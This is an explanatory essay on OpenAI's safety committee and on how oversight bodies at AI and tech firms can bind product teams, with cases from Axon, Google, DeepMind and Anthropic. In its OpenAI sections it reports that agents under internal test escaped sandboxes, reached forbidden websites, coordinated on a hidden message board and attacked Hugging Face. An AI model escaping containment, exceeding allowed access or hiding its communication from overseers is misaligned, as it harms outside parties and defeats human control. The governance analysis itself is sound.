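In September 2024, OpenAI made the committee an independent board committee. Altman left it, and a spokesperson declined to tell Obsolete why. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release over safety concerns.

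According to the same post, "company leadership" will brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Members also receive regular reports on tests and how released models behave, and have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. That engagement could be a direct line to the technical teams, depending on who chooses the representatives and whether their managers sit in. OpenAI hasn't published those details.

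The reform removed the technical staff from the committee along with the chief executive. The new members can object much more freely, but they depend on briefings to learn what the old members saw at work. OpenAI could have kept one or two engineers, chosen by the committee, as non-voting members.

### The 2025 agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its commercial business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, allowed this in return for written commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of campaigners who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, lists those commitments.

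The committee belongs to the Foundation's board and oversees safety and security at the company. It can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, and a contract gives it the right to approve or reject company actions that concern safety and security. On these questions, directors of the company may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The company must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

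Kolter, as chair, may sit only on the Foundation's board, but he can attend every meeting of the company's board. He also has access to the information that board receives about AI safety decisions, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). But if executives leave a failed test out of the board papers, this access doesn't help him find it.

Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They made those powers harder to remove, since the company has now promised two state governments that the committee will have them. The scope of those powers is unclear because neither the contract nor the company's definition of a safety and security matter is public. For example, executives might treat the design of a test environment as an ordinary research decision and never ask the committee to approve it.

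### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company decides whether a model could cause severe harm and what safeguards it needs. The April 2025 version divides the work among a staff committee, the executives and the board committee.

| | What it works from | What it decides | Who chooses its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Staff reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work | Whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards are enough, as advice to the executives | The executives |
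| Chief executive, or someone he designates | The group's advice | Whether to release the model and how much remaining risk to accept | The company's board |
| Safety and Security Committee | Briefings and any reports it asks the executives for | Whether to step in, for example by delaying the release | The Foundation's board |

The Safety Advisory Group probably knows the most about a model's dangers, but it has the least power. In early 2025, OpenAI put all its safety governance under the group, which Sandhini Agarwal chaired at the time. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the group's leaders serve one-year terms to combine experience with fresh views. These terms also let executives choose a new chair every year. The framework doesn't name the members, so outsiders can't check how many work for the managers whose models they assess.

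If the group advises against releasing a model and Altman releases it anyway, the board can reverse his decision. But the committee has to learn about the advice in time, and its briefings come from executives. It can't ask for a report unless it knows there is something to ask about. OpenAI could easily fix this by having the group send each recommendation to the committee and the chief executive at the same time.

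In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had "critical" cyber capabilities, so it slowed the work as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI therefore acted on a test result at a commercial cost, but it has not said who made the decision, so the episode doesn't show whether the committee played any part.

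The framework contained no safeguards for a model this capable, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced only on 18 August that it would rewrite the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, gives both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for stronger safeguards. The coalition Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising rules it should already have had. It also points out that the framework, 17 months old by September, still described a company with one board. The framework didn't specify which of the two boards an unhappy adviser should turn to.

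### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's AI safety law and the EU code of practice. The Safety and Security Committee's one explicit job under the framework is to receive important changes to it "for oversight". OpenAI publishes those changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. The Safety Advisory Group and several senior managers can propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. In September 2024, OpenAI had promised an integrated safety framework that the committee would approve, which is a stronger right than being shown changes.

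A more useful addition requires OpenAI to draw on the Safety Advisory Group's advice and record, for each model, why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. A committee member who reads this record can later check whether any of those things has happened, without waiting for an executive to bring it up.

The framework is much weaker on incidents. In the response plan it describes, employees, users and monitoring software can all report a problem, and staff then judge how severe it is and notify "appropriate internal teams". The framework doesn't mention telling the committee, though the full plan isn't public and may include that step. Two months before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's published rules did not entitle its main safety overseers to be told about incidents.

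Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the new rules, but some of the stricter promises, such as stopping development of a model at the critical level, appear only in the older document. OpenAI says the new framework covers the legal minimum and the older one covers what the company does beyond it. Both descriptions are accurate. The new framework also mostly covers models that customers can use, so little of it would have applied to agents in an internal test.

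### Kolter's testimony

In November 2025, Kolter wouldn't tell O'Brien whether his committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. On 12 May 2026, he testified that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that in many other cases its requests for more data before a final review had ended up delaying a model. He also said that nobody had pushed back, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain cites.

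This is the best public evidence that the committee has real influence. The delays caused by requests for data show how a release gate can strengthen a right to information. If a model can't be released until the committee has finished its review, a slow answer hurts the executives, so they have a good reason to send the data the same day.

That pressure disappears when no release is waiting. The company loses nothing if it takes weeks to answer a committee's question about how agents behave in an internal test. OpenAI's worst failure, in which agents attacked Hugging Face, happened during such a test, when the committee had the least leverage.

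Kolter didn't identify the models, explain the delays or say how many releases the committee had reviewed. Two delays in five reviews would suggest a far stricter committee than two in 50. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respected the committee or that they found its requests easy to accept.

### Part-time members and no visible staff

Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026). They work for the company, in teams that test models, train them to follow human values, write rules for how they behave or investigate misuse. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to give away money but still had no chief executive.

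At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". The coalition thinks this description conflicts with the Foundation's duty to oversee safety. The remark is less damning in context, because a lawyer had asked him whether the Foundation had staff doing safety research, and oversight doesn't require a research department.

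The committee may have staff despite the lack of public evidence. The company may be lending it people under a support contract that it keeps private, though executives would presumably still decide those people's promotions. A staff of three or four, hired by Kolter and paid by the Foundation, would cost very little compared with the Foundation's stake in OpenAI, which is worth close to $200 billion. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's group could hire staff. Ten months later, he signed the coalition's report.

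### Whether the committee knew about the sandbox failures

Weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had seen agents get around sandboxes, the isolated environments that are supposed to keep models under test away from other systems. Not For Private Gain points out that no public record shows whether anyone told the committee about this. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but that doesn't show what the committee knew before the attack.

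The committee probably didn't know about the agents' message board, since the leaders who handled the server failure in early July didn't know either. It could still have heard about the cases of forbidden internet access that a team noticed in May. If it did, its members have to explain why testing continued. Otherwise, OpenAI has to explain why the finding never reached them.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information about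 the rest.

These are allegations, and the total depends on what counts as losing control. An agent briefly reaching a forbidden website might count, although that is far less serious than an agent attacking another company. But someone at OpenAI had a list of more than 80 incidents, and outsiders don't know whether the committee saw it. Kolter had a right to the company board's information, but that would have included the list only if executives had given it to that board.

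### Safety teams under a research executive

Just before the attack, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told employees that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who received the new title of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

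The change lets Glaese have researchers alter how they train a model as soon as a safety team finds a fault, without negotiating with another department. The drawback is that one person now weighs the research schedule against the safety finding. When two executives disagree about a delay, they leave e-mails and one of them may take the matter to the board, but the committee may hear only the result if Glaese decides alone.

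The EU code expects an executive without research duties to monitor severe risks. That also can't be Glaese, who has research duties. OpenAI's chief compliance officer might fill the role, but the company hasn't said who does.

The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, telling The Next Web that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. They disagree about whether that still amounts to a Preparedness team.

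The Financial Times reports that OpenAI closed the team more than two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The reorganisation therefore can't have caused OpenAI to miss the agents, though Heidecke's departure might have distracted people. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, wrongly places the closure right before the attack.

The Next Web makes a fair argument for splitting up the work. A central risk team can become the place where warnings "go to be filed", while specialists inside other teams are close to the engineers who can fix problems. But the old arrangement was simpler for the committee, because one team could describe all of a model's risks. Jain now has that overview, and she works for Glaese.

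Repeated leadership changes make this worse. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of his job as head of Preparedness. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in early 2025 to work on health care as an intern. Dylan Scandinaro took over in February 2026 and moved to other work about five months later. This turnover makes it harder for part-time directors to know whom to call about catastrophic risks. Staff also had trouble keeping track. A former employee told Obsolete that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised on safety or whether anyone had followed through.

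### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, which improved its ability to question what it hears. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. The committee now has two members, Christiano and Kolter, who can question a test report, though they would still need staff to rerun the test.

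Christiano is also unlikely to be lenient with the company out of optimism. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three, and doesn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to make that risk acceptable. He is keeping his government job, so he is another part-time member, though an unusually well qualified one. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government job he will recuse himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

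His appointment also met the agreements' one-year deadline for the Foundation to find a second director who doesn't sit on the company's board, with about six weeks to spare according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards. It helps that they hear what executives tell the company, but they are partly overseeing themselves when they oversee it.

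The committee may also be getting information that doesn't come through executives. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Mikita Balesni, one of three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had been discussing safety commitments with board members as part of his job. The outside assessors described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* could become another source if the committee can talk to them without executives present.

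### What remains unknown

Christiano wants the world to judge AI companies by behaviour that outsiders can verify. His own committee is very hard to judge that way because most of the relevant records are confidential. OpenAI could answer the main questions with documents it probably already has.

| What outsiders don't know | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether the committee heard about the sandbox failures before the attack | Its briefing papers and minutes from May to July 2026 |
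| Whether executives passed on the two employees' warning about monitoring | The same papers, for the months before |
| How strict the committee is | A list of the releases it reviewed, with any delay and the reason |
| Who decided to slow Astra | The Safety Advisory Group's advice and the record of the decision |
| Which company actions need the committee's approval | The contract between the Foundation and the company |
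| Who works for the committee | The support contract, with the number of staff and their employer |

OpenAI could reasonably remove any details in these papers that would help an attacker. Withholding the number of reviews or staff would be harder to justify. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to cover several of these points in the annual public report that the agreements require.

Answers about the committee's work may come out in court first. Kolter refused to tell a reporter whether his committee had ever delayed a model, but answered the question on the witness stand six months later. California's case names the Foundation as a defendant, so the state's lawyers can ask for the committee's minutes.

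## How the committee's decisions bind product teams

Suppose the safety committee decides that the customer-service model must not launch while it leaks customers' details, but its note to the product manager asks only for "further work on privacy". The product manager adds a privacy notice to the chat window and launches on time. Because the notice counts as further work on privacy, the committee will struggle to show that anyone ignored its decision.

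A decision binds a team only if a stranger could check whether the team has carried it out. The committee could have written this instead:

| Part of the decision | What the committee writes |
|---|---|
| Condition | The model reveals no other customer's details in 3,000 new test prompts, spread across all five launch languages |
| Owner | The engineering lead, by name |
| Deadline | Results by 14 March, and the committee's reply within two working days |
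| Test | A tester from another team writes the prompts, runs them on the exact version that customers will get, and records every run |
| Release gate | The deployment software won't send the model to customers until the committee has recorded its approval |

A team could eventually pass a much smaller test just by retaking it. Suppose a model leaks in 1% of conversations, and the team can try another 200 prompts whenever it fails. The team then has about an even chance of passing within five attempts without changing the model. With 3,000 prompts, the same model has practically no chance of passing. The committee still needs the record of every run, because a team that passes on its ninth attempt has probably not fixed much.

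The owner of a condition should be one person who can assign engineers to the fix. If the product and privacy teams own it together, each can wait for the other. *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux, 2022) recommends naming the owner of each risk before a project starts. Two consultants and a business school professor wrote it, and their advice draws on how banks handle financial risk.

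For a new product, the launch gate largely enforces the deadline, because a team that finishes late launches late. A system already in use has no launch to delay, so the committee has to write down what will happen if the team misses the deadline, for example that the company will switch off the model's access to customer records.

A release gate is strongest when it is built into the software. Many companies already block an engineer from changing important code until a second engineer approves, and the committee's approval can work the same way. A box on a launch checklist is much weaker, because someone in a hurry can tick it without the committee's approval. The gate also has to cover every release, including previews and trials in one country. Microsoft bypassed a joint review this way with its early use of GPT-4 in India.

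### Advice, written answers and vetoes

How firmly the gate stays shut depends on the committee's authority.

| Authority | What executives must do | Two days before launch | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | They can launch and read the advice later | The launch goes ahead |
| Advice that needs a written answer | Accept it, or refuse and give reasons | They can launch once a named executive has signed the answer | The launch waits, if the rule says the answer comes first |
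| Veto | Meet the condition, or ask the board of directors to lift it | They wait, or remove the feature that failed | The launch waits |

Advice can work well when a launch is months away and the fix is easy. Two days before a launch, executives who have promised customers a date have a strong reason to put off reading the committee's advice, and they face no consequences for doing so.

Requiring executives to answer a safety committee's recommendations in writing makes them take responsibility for any they refuse. US law sets a similar requirement for the secretary of transportation, who has 90 days to reply in writing to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board. The reply must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. Ninety days may be soon enough for a rule about railway signals, but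 a product launch can be days away, so a safety committee needs the answer before the launch goes ahead. The executive can still refuse, as Michael Griffin did when he launched the shuttle in 2006 over two recorded objections, but can't later claim not to have known about the committee's concerns.

Written answers easily turn into boilerplate. Companies listed in Britain have to follow a governance code or explain why they don't. *Corporate governance in the UK* (2010), by Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud, found that more companies followed the code over time, but those that departed from it often gave stock explanations. A committee can make boilerplate harder to write by asking the executive to state which risk remains, how large it is and why the launch can't wait, and by sending the answer to the directors.

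Under a veto, delay costs the executives their launch date, as it did when OpenAI's committee asked for more data.

### Axon's board and the Taser drones

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for the police, created an outside board in 2018 to advise it on AI, "not to formally approve particular products". According to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), Axon's engineers answered the board's detailed written questions, the chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly came to its meetings, and the company had always provided the information it asked for. Axon had also promised to consult the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns.

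For about four years, Axon often took the advice. It kept face recognition off its body cameras and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. It also adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations on Fleet 3, a police-car camera system that can read number plates, according to *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* by the Policing Project, the New York University centre that provided the board's staff.

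In 2021, Axon told the board that it planned a Taser called ION, which police could mount on a drone or robot. Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023) describe what followed in *Axon's Project ION*. Most of them are board members who later resigned, so their account says less about Axon's side. The board spent more than a year on ION and narrowed the question to whether to pilot it for a single use. Tasers reach 25 feet (about 8 metres) at most, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun. In the pilot, they could send a drone carrying a Taser instead.

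The members first wrote the safeguards that a pilot would need. One was a lock that would keep the Taser from firing until a supervisor confirmed that the police agency's rules allowed it. The lock was effectively a release gate inside the product, and anyone could test it. Other safeguards were much vaguer. The members wanted "high accuracy rates" in different weather but declined to set exact benchmarks, so Axon could not tell when it had met the condition.

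In May 2022, the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot, even assuming Axon would adopt every safeguard. The four members in favour thought the safeguards were good enough to try the drones in a few cities, given that US police had shot and killed over a thousand people in the past year. The majority doubted that police would follow the safeguards. The country has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another. A successful pilot might also lead to sales to agencies far less careful than those in the trial.

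On 24 May, a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the board's vote on the police pilot, Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Remote operators would fly them inside schools and other public places using networked cameras. The board had briefly discussed school shootings as a possible use but had never evaluated it or proposed safeguards, and it had not yet explained its vote to Axon. Axon told the members about the announcement only shortly beforehand. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

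Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. They knew that the board could only advise, and had seen Axon reject its advice before. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they objected that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. They had also warned for years against the constant camera surveillance that the plan required, and they saw no realistic chance that the drones would work. Many of them felt that Axon was exploiting the recent shootings.

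Axon then paused the project. Balsamo reports in *Company halts plans for Taser drone* that Smith called it unfortunate that members had left before the company had heard or could address their technical questions. His complaint had some merit, since the board was still working on its reasons, but he had chosen the announcement date himself.

An ordinary release gate would not have stopped Smith, because Axon had no drone to release. A company that wants its committee's view before it commits itself has to gate public announcements as well as releases. A written-answer rule might have worked better, because Smith would have had to wait for the board's reasons and reply to them. The resignations brought about the pause that the vote had not, but members can resign only once and lose their access when they do.

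In September 2022, Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders to advise it on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, although an Axon executive vice-president leads it. A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles on Axon's website. Axon wouldn't say directly whether the council was advising it on armed drones, which the company was still exploring as an early concept.

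### Google's external council

*An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced Google's outside advisory board on 26 March 2019. Google closed the board on 4 April, before it had met or given any advice.

The immediate cause was a dispute over two of its eight members. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company. Almost a thousand Google employees, academics and other technology workers signed a letter against the council's membership, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* (2019). Google concluded that the council couldn't function as intended "in the current environment".

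Choosing different members would not have connected the council to product decisions. Google (2019) described the council's task as providing "a diverse set of perspectives to inform our work". VentureBeat's *Google gathers an external panel to consider AI challenges* (2019) reports that the council's four meetings would lead to a published summary of its findings by the end of the year. Candelon and colleagues note that it was unclear which projects the council would monitor, whom it would report to or which executives would act on its recommendations.

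The council would have had some input into Google's policies. Joanna Bryson, one of its members, expected to spend the whole first meeting looking for weaknesses in a draft policy on face recognition. *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) puts that meeting at a quarter or more of the time Google wanted from members. This was a sensible use of outsiders because Google could still have changed the draft. But a policy affects a product only when someone applies it, and Google announced no rule requiring launches to wait for the council or executives to respond to it.

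Candelon and colleagues think this weak design left the council unable to withstand scepticism about its role. The membership dispute seems to have mattered more, since the council closed before anyone could ignore its advice. The design may still have made the council easy to abandon, because no launch depended on it.

### Google DeepMind's launch reviews

Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, has built its reviews into the release process. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, a staff committee, recommends whether a project should continue and under what "safety and ethics stipulations", which are much like the condition on the customer-service model. Schuett and colleagues credit an earlier DeepMind committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

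The company's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how the council can get results that developers haven't tuned their model to produce. Developers run their own tests during training, and people outside the development team then run separate "assurance evaluations", which inform the decision on release. The developers learn the main findings but don't see the prompts, so they can't train the model to pass. A smaller company can copy this arrangement cheaply by asking two product teams to test each other's models.

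Severe risks have their own gate under the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version dates from September 2025. It works in four steps:

1. The company defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, for example by giving real help to someone building a weapon of mass destruction.
2. Staff test models regularly and set an alert threshold below each level, so that they have time to prepare.
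3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company draws up a response plan, which may include putting development or release on hold.
4. If a model reaches the critical level, developers write a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. A governance body has to accept it before the company launches the model externally.

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level and released it, but began testing more often and sped up work on safeguards. Because the alert threshold is below the critical level, engineers could work on safeguards before a launch depended on them.

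The safety case, like OpenAI's new pause rule, puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. This suits a company that knows its tests are incomplete.

A rule that requires approval before a launch covers only what the company counts as a launch. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. At the time, the framework required approval of a safety case before "general availability", a later stage. The company said it had tested the model before release, and nothing suggests that it was dangerous. But an experimental model with a large public audience can do much the same harm as a finished one. Google announced the third version of the framework with a promise to review safety cases before "external launches", and extended the reviews to some large internal uses of models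 that can do AI research.

Google DeepMind's process is a good example of how to set conditions and tests, but a weaker example of independence. The council's members are employees, and the company's chief operating officer has served as one of the council's chairs. She can get a team to act on a condition the same day, but she also shares responsibility for the company's commercial results. Outsiders can't tell how often the council has held back a model, because the company doesn't publish a list of the models it has delayed or changed.

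### Objections to a veto

Candelon and colleagues would go beyond recommendations by letting a review board veto any AI project and requiring it to sign off on every one. The most common objection is that a committee reviewing every small change will delay harmless products and can also delay repairs. If engineers find that the customer-service model is leaking in use, the company wants to release the fix that afternoon.

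A company can limit the delay by reserving the veto for a short list of serious findings and letting urgent repairs go ahead with a review afterwards. It can also give the committee a time limit, which should start only when the evidence is complete. Otherwise, a team could withhold a test result until the time ran out. Candelon and colleagues argue that a stronger and more credible board is less likely to become a bottleneck. They offer no evidence for this, though a clear veto might save teams weeks of informal negotiation.

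Teams may also hide work from a committee that can stop it. They can call a product an experiment, divide it into parts too small to need review, or skip a test the product would fail. A gate in the deployment software catches much of this, because even an undeclared product needs approval to reach customers. But the gate can't reveal that a team skipped a test, so the committee has to choose some of the tests itself and have people outside the team run them.

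The hardest objection to answer concerns the choice of members. Executives who can ignore advice have little to lose by inviting sharp critics, as Axon did. If the same critics could block a product, executives would look for more agreeable people. A company might therefore replace a well-informed, outspoken advisory board with a committee that never uses its veto. Having the board of directors appoint the members reduces this risk, but directors can want a quiet committee too. Executives may also tighten their control over a body that has no veto, as Axon's replacement council shows.

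Finally, a veto can make it unclear who is responsible. If the committee approves a model that causes harm, the executives can use the approval to deflect blame. The gate should therefore require two signatures, one from the committee to record that its conditions are met and one from an executive to accept the remaining risk.

Most companies probably do best by giving the committee a veto over a few written conditions and using a written-answer rule for everything else. A leak of customers' details is easy to define and hard to undo, so it belongs on the veto list. Whether a chatbot sounds too friendly is a matter of judgement, and an executive can reasonably overrule the committee on it. The directors should be able to lift a veto, but only in writing and after hearing from the committee.

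### When engineers think a condition is wrong

Committees make technical mistakes. Suppose the customer-service model fails 12 of the 3,000 prompts, and the engineers find that all 12 involve joint accounts. The model told one account holder about an order placed by the other, which the company's rules allow. Under the committee's condition, these correct answers count as leaks, so the team could meet it only by making the model worse.

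The engineers need a quick way to challenge the condition. They could send the committee the 12 transcripts, explain the error and propose new wording that protects customers just as well. A committee member who understands such tests and didn't write the condition should reply within two working days. If the two sides still disagree, a specialist from outside the team can examine the transcripts. The gate stays shut until the disagreement is resolved, because teams would have a reason to object to every condition if objecting opened it.

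The committee should be wary of changing a condition after the model has failed it, because a team that tries can find a reason to exclude almost any failure. A safer rule is to correct the wording, record why, and run the test again with new prompts. If the engineers are right about joint accounts, the model should pass the second test.

Engineers can also help the committee find a better condition. When Axon's board studied face recognition in 2019, it took into account that a body camera's battery couldn't power continuous face scanning for a whole shift. An officer would probably have to switch the scanning on, which gave the board a natural point to require a reason or a supervisor's approval. Without that detail, the board might have written a rule for cameras that scan all shift, which the battery didn't allow.

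### Learning whether the conditions worked

A committee needs to hear what happens after a launch, or it will keep repeating its mistakes. Three months after the launch, customers may report that the model leaks details in voice calls, which the 3,000 written prompts didn't cover. The owner of the condition should pass such reports to the committee so it can add voice calls to the test for the next model.

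Unnecessary conditions are harder to spot, because a launch without incidents can mean either that the condition worked or that the problem never existed. Test records can help show which. If the test found 30 leaks that engineers then fixed, it was worth the delay. If it has found nothing in ten launches, the committee could reduce it to a spot check. Without these records, members tend to add conditions and never remove any, since nobody blames them for a product that launched three weeks late.

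The people who wrote Axon's conditions on face recognition were gone by the time police began testing it on the company's body cameras. In 2019, the board concluded that Axon should not put the technology on body cameras until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. The board preferred to measure false matches and missed matches separately, but set no maximum for either. In December 2025, the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Smith said the technology had "become significantly more accurate", according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Axon also acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin.

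Axon (2025) said it was proceeding with insights from its replacement council. Friedman, the former chair, wanted evidence that the technology had improved enough, and asked Axon to publish its evaluations. If his board had written down a maximum rate of false matches for each group, anyone with the results could now check them against it. The Edmonton trial could produce some of those results, because the police planned to analyse the matches at the station without alerting the roughly 50 officers wearing the cameras. But the trial ran only in daylight, so it can't show how well the cameras recognise faces at night.

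## Channels for staff who disagree with their managers

A precise launch condition still depends on someone reporting the test honestly. Suppose the committee asked for the customer-service model to be tested with prompts in five languages, but the testers used only English. The engineer testing the model learns that the product manager is about to record a pass. The engineer would normally tell the team lead, who would tell the product manager, even though the complaint is about the product manager. An honest product manager would promptly correct the record, but one who badly needs the launch would say that English was enough, and the complaint would go no further.

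Companies should keep the ordinary route of reporting concerns to a manager, because managers can fix most problems faster than anyone else and few complaints involve misconduct. Engineers need another route for the rest. An engineer can send a test result to the committee without accusing anyone, but a complaint about a manager is an accusation, so the person making it needs a protected channel.

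### How Anthropic's staff report violations

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists three main channels for staff to raise safety concerns. An emergency system handles incidents such as harmful uses of the company's services, and a forum takes suggestions for improving safety. The third channel takes anonymous reports that the company may have broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. These reports are governed by a separate noncompliance policy, which Anthropic revised internally in February 2026 and published in its new version in March.

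Suppose an employee suspects that colleagues skipped a test that the Responsible Scaling Policy requires. The process has four steps:

1. **Informal question.** The February revision lets staff ask informally about a possible violation. The employee may learn that the test has only moved to next week, and nobody has to accuse anyone.
2. **Report.** An employee who wants to stay anonymous can use a reporting platform run by an outside company, NAVEX. The link also works from a private device. The platform issues a random password, so the employee can return to add documents and answer questions without giving a name.
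3. **Investigation.** Reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy from October 2024 required the company to track and investigate them, correct any violation it confirmed, and record what it did.
4. **Report to the board.** The same version required the officer to update the directors regularly on substantial cases and overall trends.

Anonymous reports often leave out a detail, such as the date of a test run. The return password lets an investigator ask for it, and without the answer the investigator may have to drop the case.

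The process depends heavily on the officer. When AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reviewed an earlier version of the noncompliance policy, the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. He could quickly tell whether a skipped test mattered, but some reports would concern research he was responsible for. An officer who decides which cases are "substantial" also controls which ones the directors hear about. A company could limit this discretion by giving the directors a one-line summary of every report, including those the officer closed.

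AIWI points out that the policy was never meant to cover all misconduct. Anthropic handled other violations of law under separate policies, which it had not published at the time. But outside research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models also seemed able to use the channel, and they may see problems that employees miss.

Many concerns never reach a channel like this because the employee mentions them to a manager over lunch, and the manager doesn't treat the conversation as a report. Companies should require managers to pass on these concerns within a day, even if they think the concerns are mistaken. They should also forbid managers to investigate complaints about themselves or to try to find out who else has complained.

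### Reports about the officer or the chief executive

Anthropic's rules require reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer to go to at least one director. Under the version AIWI reviewed, they went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who meets the requirement because she sits on the board. But she is also an executive and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. She could probably judge fairly whether the officer had missed a deadline. A complaint about a Risk Report would be harder for her to judge, because the officer and the chief executive approve Risk Reports together and she would have to investigate her brother.

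A report about the chief executive should go to a director who isn't an executive and whose seat the chief executive doesn't control. At Anthropic, a director elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust would fit. Staff can name the person they are complaining about on the reporting form, and the system can automatically send the complaint to someone else. The director also needs a budget to hire an outside investigator without asking the chief executive. The company has to check who can open the director's messages, because they aren't confidential if an executive's assistant reads them.

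### Disagreements in which nobody broke a rule

An employee may also think that colleagues followed every rule and still reached the wrong conclusion. For example, the engineer might accept that the customer-service model passed its test but believe that the test was too easy. A channel for reporting violations doesn't fit this complaint.

A staff member at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who disagrees with an official technical position can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel, normally of three people who did not work on the decision, reviews the argument. One of them comes from a list of names that the employee proposes. A senior manager then issues a written decision, which the employee can appeal to someone higher up.

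The employee doesn't have to accuse anyone, and the answer must address the technical argument. But managers still make the decision, and a review can take months. A safety committee could run a faster version for launches, with one reviewer from another team and an answer within a few days.

### The internal channel that California requires

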